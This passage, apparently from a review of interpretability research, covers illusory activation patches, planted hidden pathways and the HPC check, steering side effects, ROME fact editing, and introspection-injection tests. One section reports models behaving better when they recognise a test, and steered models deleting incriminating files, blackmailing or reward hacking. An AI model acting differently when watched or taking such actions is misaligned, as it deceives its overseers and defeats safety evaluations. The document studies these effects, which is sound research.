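They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that each such patch has a matching ROME-style weight edit with almost the same effect on the output. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME can rewrite a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit still changes the model's answer in that case, but its success is poor evidence of where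 the fact was stored.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these patches reveal facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find them. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part.

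They illustrate this with the toy network's third coordinate, v = (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the right direction. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v raises the output from 1 to 5. Using the remainder alone raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the test would reject the correct direction.

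This counterexample depends on whether the vector is rescaled. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the result even worse, but rescaling restores the full effect and gives an output of 5. However, the illusory diagonal also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice the share that the correct direction keeps. So in this network, removing the disconnected part can't distinguish the illusory direction from the correct one, with or without rescaling. The toy network has a single output, so this doesn't show that the test fails in an MLP block with 768 outputs.

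Wu and colleagues also object to the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small. The direction in the MLP block switched only 4.2 percent of answers, which they take as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that the logit difference can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes half of the difference is important even if it rarely switches the answer by itself. That seems reasonable here, since the average difference was about 3.5 logits, far larger than in the example.

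The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model repeat the source's answer would pass this test but probably wouldn't work for any other fact. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

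Makelov and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate response, but they had already considered the main conceptual objection in the 2023 paper. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), adds (1, −1), so one could say that both diagonals carry the concept and that their effects on the output normally cancel. Rotating the toy network's coordinates can also make the illusory direction look like the real one. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule out this reading for any particular MLP block. They find it implausible in general, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in block after block, including one with random weights. They also assume that attention heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units, so a rotation shouldn't mix the two.

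A patched direction can control the network without explaining how the network normally reaches its answer. It's hard to tell how often this happens in practice because nobody knows the true mechanism in most models.

### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Liu and Chen avoided this problem with the added pathways described at the start. They ran GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In the gender task, a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "is" or "are".

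Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP block after the patched layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts. If the largest value is 3, with a standard deviation of 1, Liu and Chen might set b to 3.5. A patch that pushes u·x to 4.5 then gives a = 1, which moves the logit difference between the two answers by about 3.

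They planted 24 units at a time. Ordinary inputs vary a lot along half of the units' directions, so a patch could activate these units by going too far in a normal direction. Ordinary inputs barely vary along the other half, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

Each unit affected the output in one of four ways. Some wrote to it directly, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread their effect over 64 neurons. Liu and Chen call these three pathways unit-visible because they make individual units unusually active. The fourth pathway, called in-range, drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

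Liu and Chen then ran each intervention twice, with the planted units on and off. If the patch produced the predicted answer only with the units on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They also recorded whether the patch was pathway-dominated, meaning that the units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. For example, a patch with a margin of 2 logits with the units on and 0.5 with them off is pathway-dominated, but it is not a wrong-mechanism success because it still produces the predicted answer with the units off.

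### Why distance from normal doesn't find them

Liu and Chen used these labels to test whether the distance scores from the previous section detect wrong-mechanism successes. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway, which is worse than guessing. Patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

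Reversing the scores, so that a small distance counts as suspicious, wouldn't help. On the agreement task, the same two measures were close to chance in the Pythia models (0.47 to 0.62). When Liu and Chen included unsuccessful patches, larger distances went with more reliance on the pathways. Across models, tasks and pathways, the Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, and Grant and colleagues' test for harmless divergence scored from 0.23 to 0.87. A researcher who didn't know what kind of pathway to expect couldn't rely on either measure.

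Distance scores also raise many false alarms. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases. At those thresholds, the three distance scores flagged 93 to 100 percent of the harmless cases, while Grant and colleagues' test flagged 4 percent.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The pathway-dominated share of 81 to 100 percent mentioned at the start applies to DAS on the gender task with unit-visible pathways. With in-range pathways, the share was 6 to 25 percent.

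The results on the agreement task varied more. With unit-visible pathways, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2, 17 to 26 percent in Pythia-1.4B, about 46 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to the strong natural signal for singular and plural. DAS searches only for a direction that changes the answer, so it's likely to find one that works through whichever mechanism is easiest to trigger.

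Liu and Chen found the same problem with directions learned in the unmodified models. They applied these directions after planting the pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times the ordinary patch size. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, 31 to 77 percent of the successes were pathway-dominated. Even a patch along a direction that the model really uses can therefore succeed for the wrong reason if the patch is too large.

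A further test made the genuine mechanism harder to reach by barring restricted DAS from the 32 directions in which activations vary most and from the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples with unit-visible pathways, and 76 to 100 percent of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass a patch there. Liu and Chen made all their patches in the residual stream. Following this advice may still help avoid the illusion inside MLP blocks, but it doesn't prevent a patch from activating unused units in later layers.

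### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks for abnormal activity after the patch and measures how much the answer depends on it. It works as follows:

1. Run the unpatched model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, such as "he" or "she", record the normal range of every neuron in the later MLP blocks, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
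2. Apply the patch and record the answer and the logit difference, D.
3. Run the patched model again, but force each of those neurons back into its normal range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values. Call the new logit difference D′.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts.

If D is positive for the answer the patched model gave, then

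HPC = max(0, D − D′) / typical margin

Suppose the typical margin is 4 logits and a patch gives "she" a 3-logit lead over "he". If "he" leads by 2 in the corrected run, then D′ = −2 and HPC is 5/4 = 1.25, so the answer depended on abnormal activity. If "she" still leads by 2.8 in the corrected run, HPC is only 0.05. Divergence that doesn't change later layers' activity gives an HPC of zero. Researchers can use the method without knowing where a hidden pathway might be.

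The table compares AUROC on the gender task. The last column is for a version of HPC that first moves each later layer's activity towards combinations seen on ordinary prompts.

| Model | Nearest neighbour, unit-visible | HPC, unit-visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
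| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on unit-visible pathways. A measure of how unusual the later activity was, which did not test whether the answer depended on that activity, scored 0.57 to 0.94. A stricter version of HPC, which corrected only neurons that are almost never active, scored only 0.51 to 0.77 when the pathways worked through existing neurons.

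The high scores partly follow from how success was defined. Correcting a planted unit that is normally silent switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success, so they treat the unit-visible pathways as a sanity check. The scores are also less stable than the averages suggest. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some AUROC values by up to 0.21, and pooling the gender results for GPT-2 lowered HPC's scores on unit-visible pathways to between 0.68 and 0.77.

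Ordinary HPC mostly failed on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but are always equal on real inputs. A patch that sets them to 1 and 0 creates a new combination, but each value is within its normal range, so HPC changes neither. The version with projection can detect some of these combinations. It scored 0.75 to 0.90 on the agreement task but was close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

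### What the check finds in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the same models without planted units and added the IOI task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a success if its HPC was above 1, meaning that abnormal activity supplied more than a typical margin.

For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model and task. It also flagged few successes from restricted DAS. When restricted DAS excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, it succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that such patches can find real structure.

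Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, the check flagged 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the gender task, it flagged 12 to 14 percent of restricted DAS successes. All of these cases came from patches at the final token in layer 20, where the check flagged no full patches and only 2 of 808 successes of unrestricted DAS.

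The flagged patches are suspicious but not proven illusions. They relied on ordinary neurons pushed outside their usual range rather than dormant ones. Correcting those neurons can also make later layers respond, as in self-repair, so HPC may overstate how much the answer depended on them. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6 percent of examples in this task, so the flagged cases make up about 2 percent of all attempts.

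Liu and Chen tested what the check could miss by applying the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were unit-visible, but at most 2.6 percent when they were in-range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against unit-visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones. If 30 percent of successes worked through in-range pathways, the check would flag at most about 0.8 percent of all successes.

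It also corrects only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second MLP block after the patch.

### Restricting what the search can find

Instead of checking a patch afterwards, a researcher can train DAS to avoid abnormal activity. Liu and Chen added a penalty to its loss:

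L = L_DAS + 5 × (average distance of later MLP activity from normal)

"Normal" here means the activity on ordinary prompts that lead to the intended answer. The on-manifold penalty is similar to Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, but it acts on the layers after the patched activation, where the hidden pathways are, rather than on the patched activation itself.

In GPT-2, the penalty worked well on the gender task with unit-visible pathways. It cut the pathway-dominated share of DAS's successes from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while DAS's success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The planted units were still in the model, but DAS now mostly changed the answer through the model's own mechanism.

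The penalty was much less useful for restricted DAS. The success rate fell, for example from 66 to 17 percent when the pathways drove a single neuron, but 92 to 100 percent of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. So the penalty can guide the search to a genuine mechanism when the search can reach one, but it doesn't reliably make the search fail when there is none. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models. Their results also don't show whether it helps with in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS didn't rely on those pathways in these runs even without the penalty.

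The type of map the search can use also matters. DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates, so it assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and prove that, under reasonable conditions, an arbitrarily flexible map can align any neural network with any algorithm. A perfect match under such a map would then be no evidence of how the network works.

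Suppose a network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1, and its activations for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A researcher claims that the network stores the two inputs separately, and uses this list as the map between activations and inputs. To patch the first input from (1, 0) into (0, 1), the researcher uses the list to decode both activations, combines the values into (1, 1), and inserts the matching activation, 4. The network outputs yes, as predicted, and every other patch also produces the predicted output.

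Suppose a second researcher claims that the network stores the first input and whether the two inputs are equal. With a different list, this claim also passes every test. To patch equality from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the researcher keeps the first input at 1, makes the inputs equal, and again inserts 4. In both cases the researcher uses the map to look up an activation that gives the right answer, so the perfect scores can't show which set of variables the network uses, if it uses either. Any network with the same answers and four distinct activations would pass both tests.

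Requiring a linear map rules out many such lookups, but it would also miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. Without that requirement, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map is worth a given gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can also mislead, since every illusory patch in this section used one. Patching accuracy is therefore evidence about a mechanism only under an assumption about how the model encodes information, and the patch doesn't test that assumption.

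## When have side effects overturned or weakened a causal claim?

Side effects have overturned some causal claims, but more often they have narrowed them. In each case below, an intervention had the expected result, and a further check then tested whether the obvious conclusion followed.

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Steering reduces stereotyping | Failed in fine-tuned models, held in pretrained ones |
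| A feature's label predicts what steering with it will do | Narrowed: features also affected other topics |
| A successful edit shows where a model stores a fact | Failed |
| Models behave better because they recognise a test | Held in some tests, weakened in others |
| Models can notice a concept injected into their activations | Failed for yes-or-no questions in one small model, narrowed in larger ones |

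### Steering against stereotypes

A model steered away from stereotypes may not stereotype less, even if its bias score improves. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of steering on pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores hid this difference.

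Suppose a model completes sentences, and its score is the share of completions that are both sensible and free of stereotypes. Before steering, 40 percent are stereotyped, 30 percent are sensible and unstereotyped, and 30 percent are unrelated to the sentence. Steering replaces half of the unrelated completions with sensible, unstereotyped ones. The score rises from 30 to 45 percent, although 40 percent of completions are still stereotyped.

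Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so steering against one behaviour also affects others. They presented the study at a workshop for small-scale experiments. The study is better evidence that bias scores can mislead than that steering against bias generally fails.

*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its steering vectors consistently outperformed prompting and an older debiasing method on three bias benchmarks and on MMLU. The MMLU result makes general damage less likely, but a better bias score doesn't show which outputs changed, so the two studies may both be right.

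### Features that affect more than their labels suggest

Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge. Examples like this suggested that a feature's label predicts what steering with it will do. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on 29 features related to social bias and politics.

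Steering strengths ran from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general knowledge and medical questions changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. This was true for all 29 features, which suggests that the drop depended more on steering strength than on the feature's meaning. The bias results come from strengths between −5 and 5, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain them.

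Increasing the steering strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent, so the label was right about the topic but not the direction of the effect. It also raised the age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9 points.

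The features influenced the topics in their labels, as claimed, but the results contradict the further assumption that a feature will mainly affect its own topic. A broad effect can even be useful to someone who only wants to control the model. For example, strengthening the features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the benchmark.

Some of the spillover may come from associations in the model rather than from faulty features. In a small comparison, prompts about abortion and immigration had off-target effects similar to those of feature steering. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) likewise attributes effects across categories to subspaces that several behaviours share. The individual figures are also uncertain, because Anthropic estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. With 29 features and nine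 bias categories, there were 261 combinations, so some of the largest effects may be partly due to chance.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, the noise-based patching described earlier. On average, restoring early-middle MLP layers did the most to recover the right answer's probability, and edits to those layers worked well. This seemed to confirm that the model stored its facts there.

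Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best where the model stores a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. If storage location matters in this way, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

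The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

This test is limited because ROME almost always worked. Its average success score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

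They reached the same conclusion when they measured success by the neighbourhood score, so tracing didn't help predict which edits would leave related facts unchanged either.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit at one layer may outweigh the information from several others. ROME still works for editing, but its success at a layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

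Makelov and colleagues' illusory patches and Zhang and Nanda's results on noise, both described earlier, may help explain the mismatch. Hase and colleagues tested simple facts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Language models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves well only because a scenario looks like a test, safety tests will overestimate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic has investigated this by suppressing the directions that represent being tested and checking whether the model then behaves worse.

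Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and in more than 80 percent of cases it mentioned being tested. Suppressing SAE features and contrastive vectors related to testing made such mentions less common. Suppressing most of the vectors led to misaligned actions in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios, and the most effective reached 8 to 9 percent.

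As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did, and they caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the effect of the chosen features didn't come from disruption alone.

The control is weaker for the contrastive vectors because Anthropic did not standardise their lengths. The card's example of a model deleting incriminating files came from steering with one of these vectors. In that run the model did not write out any reasoning before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have degraded its reasoning.

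Comparing a vector with random features also can't rule out that the vector combines recognition of a test with a tendency to behave well. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the prompts used to build the contrastive vectors don't refer to good or bad behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model, it also found that the activity of the SAE features weakly predicted which runs would be misaligned, even among those in which the model didn't mention a test. The features therefore seem to play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

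In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, but it had no effect in a test about financial crimes. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that recognising a test explains some of the model's good behaviour in some scenarios.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, but controls using random features weakened the causal claim. In conversations run by an auditing model, suppressing the test-related directions modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but random features had a similar, smaller effect. Anthropic therefore attributes part of the increase to activations being off-distribution. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the test-related ones. The two differed clearly only in a blackmail scenario, where some test-related vectors slightly increased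 misaligned behaviour and random features did not.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, but again reports only modest effects on behaviour.

It is hard to tell whether suppression reveals these models' ordinary behaviour, because nobody knows how they would behave if they never suspected a test. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, created a case where this was known by training a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when it was being tested than in deployment. Steering made the model behave during a test as it would in deployment, even though they had built the steering vector from the model before this training. The method can therefore work, at least for a harmless habit that researchers have trained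 into a model.

An experiment on a related direction shows that one label can cover two different effects. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* used a vector that contrasts being graded automatically on correctness with being graded by a human on quality, then split it into one part for who does the grading and another for what they grade. The table gives the scores for steering away from and towards each direction at a strength of 0.1.

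| Vector | Murder scenario | Leaking scenario | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 13 → 23 |
| Automated or human | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 12 → 23 |
| Correctness or quality | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 0.66 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.62 | 18 → 17 |

The full vector changed the murder score far more than the random one did. Both changed the leaking score by 0.16, in opposite directions, so the full vector's effect on leaking could be noise. The part of the vector for automated grading had no effect on the murder or leaking scores but accounted for the whole change in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A researcher who tested only the full vector might have attributed all three changes to automated grading. The comparison used only one random vector, so it gives little idea of how much random effects vary.

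### Asking a model whether it noticed an injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, then added the vector for a word such as "dust" and asked whether the model detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

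Those 100 trials don't rule out that the injection itself makes the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. Random vectors had to be stronger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

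Counting answers can still hide a shift in the logits. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 4 on every question. If the difference starts at −10 when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005 to 0.25 percent, and the model still says no. If it starts at −3 when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, the probability rises from 5 to 73 percent. The control question about the Earth would appear to show no bias, even though the injection shifted the logits equally on both questions.

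Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the logits directly in Llama-3.1-8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect concepts injected at the first layer with 97.3 percent accuracy. But the injection moved the logit difference towards "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of about −0.01. The yes-or-no test therefore gave no evidence of introspection in this model.

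*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same correlation of 0.999 in the same model but concluded that its control had ruled out a bias towards "yes". A shared bias would produce a correlation that high, so the correlation can't support that conclusion. The paper also reports that its control signal averaged almost zero. On its stated scale, however, that would mean the model was about as likely to answer "yes" as "no" when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

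Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model could not answer correctly just by saying "yes" more often. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities appeared only for injections in early layers. The model is evidently sensitive to the location of the injection, but this might not require introspection. An altered sentence could attract more attention, which would make its number a more likely answer.

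*Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the logit test to 14 open-weight models and subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013 logits (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but results varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

The post also reports that injections tended to push both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers towards uncertainty. Answers to questions such as whether the Earth is round could shift from "yes" towards "no", which a simple preference for "yes" would not cause.

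*Latent Introspection* (2026) included a control for uncertainty in its test of whether models can detect an earlier injection. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percent on questions with obvious answers, by up to 25.8 percent on confusing factual questions, and by up to 39.1 percent on questions about introspection. Under several conditions, the confusing questions shifted more than the introspective ones. Random noise of the same magnitude had almost no effect, so the size of the injection alone doesn't explain the shifts, but introspection may not be the cause either.

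The best evidence that some detection survives comes from much larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of trials and Llama in 31.7 percent, counting only coherent replies. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). On factual questions with the answer "no", the injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" inside the model, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the reports.

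A narrower bias did explain some of Qwen's reports of injections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers and strengths where this happened less. At one such setting, Qwen still claimed in 29 percent of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims.

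The claim that models can tell what was injected held up less well. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer, and 75 percent of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". It also named the concept much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. They conclude that the models detect something unusual, and that they name the right concept because steering makes the injected word more likely.

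*Introspection or entropy* includes a reply from a researcher who disputes this. The researcher switches the vector off before the model answers and finds that models can still identify the concept. The researcher considers this major evidence for introspection, because a general bias towards "yes" could not produce the right word. Lindsey's control for the Claude models counted answers and did not measure logits, so it does not show how much of the 20 percent depends on a shift like the one in Llama.
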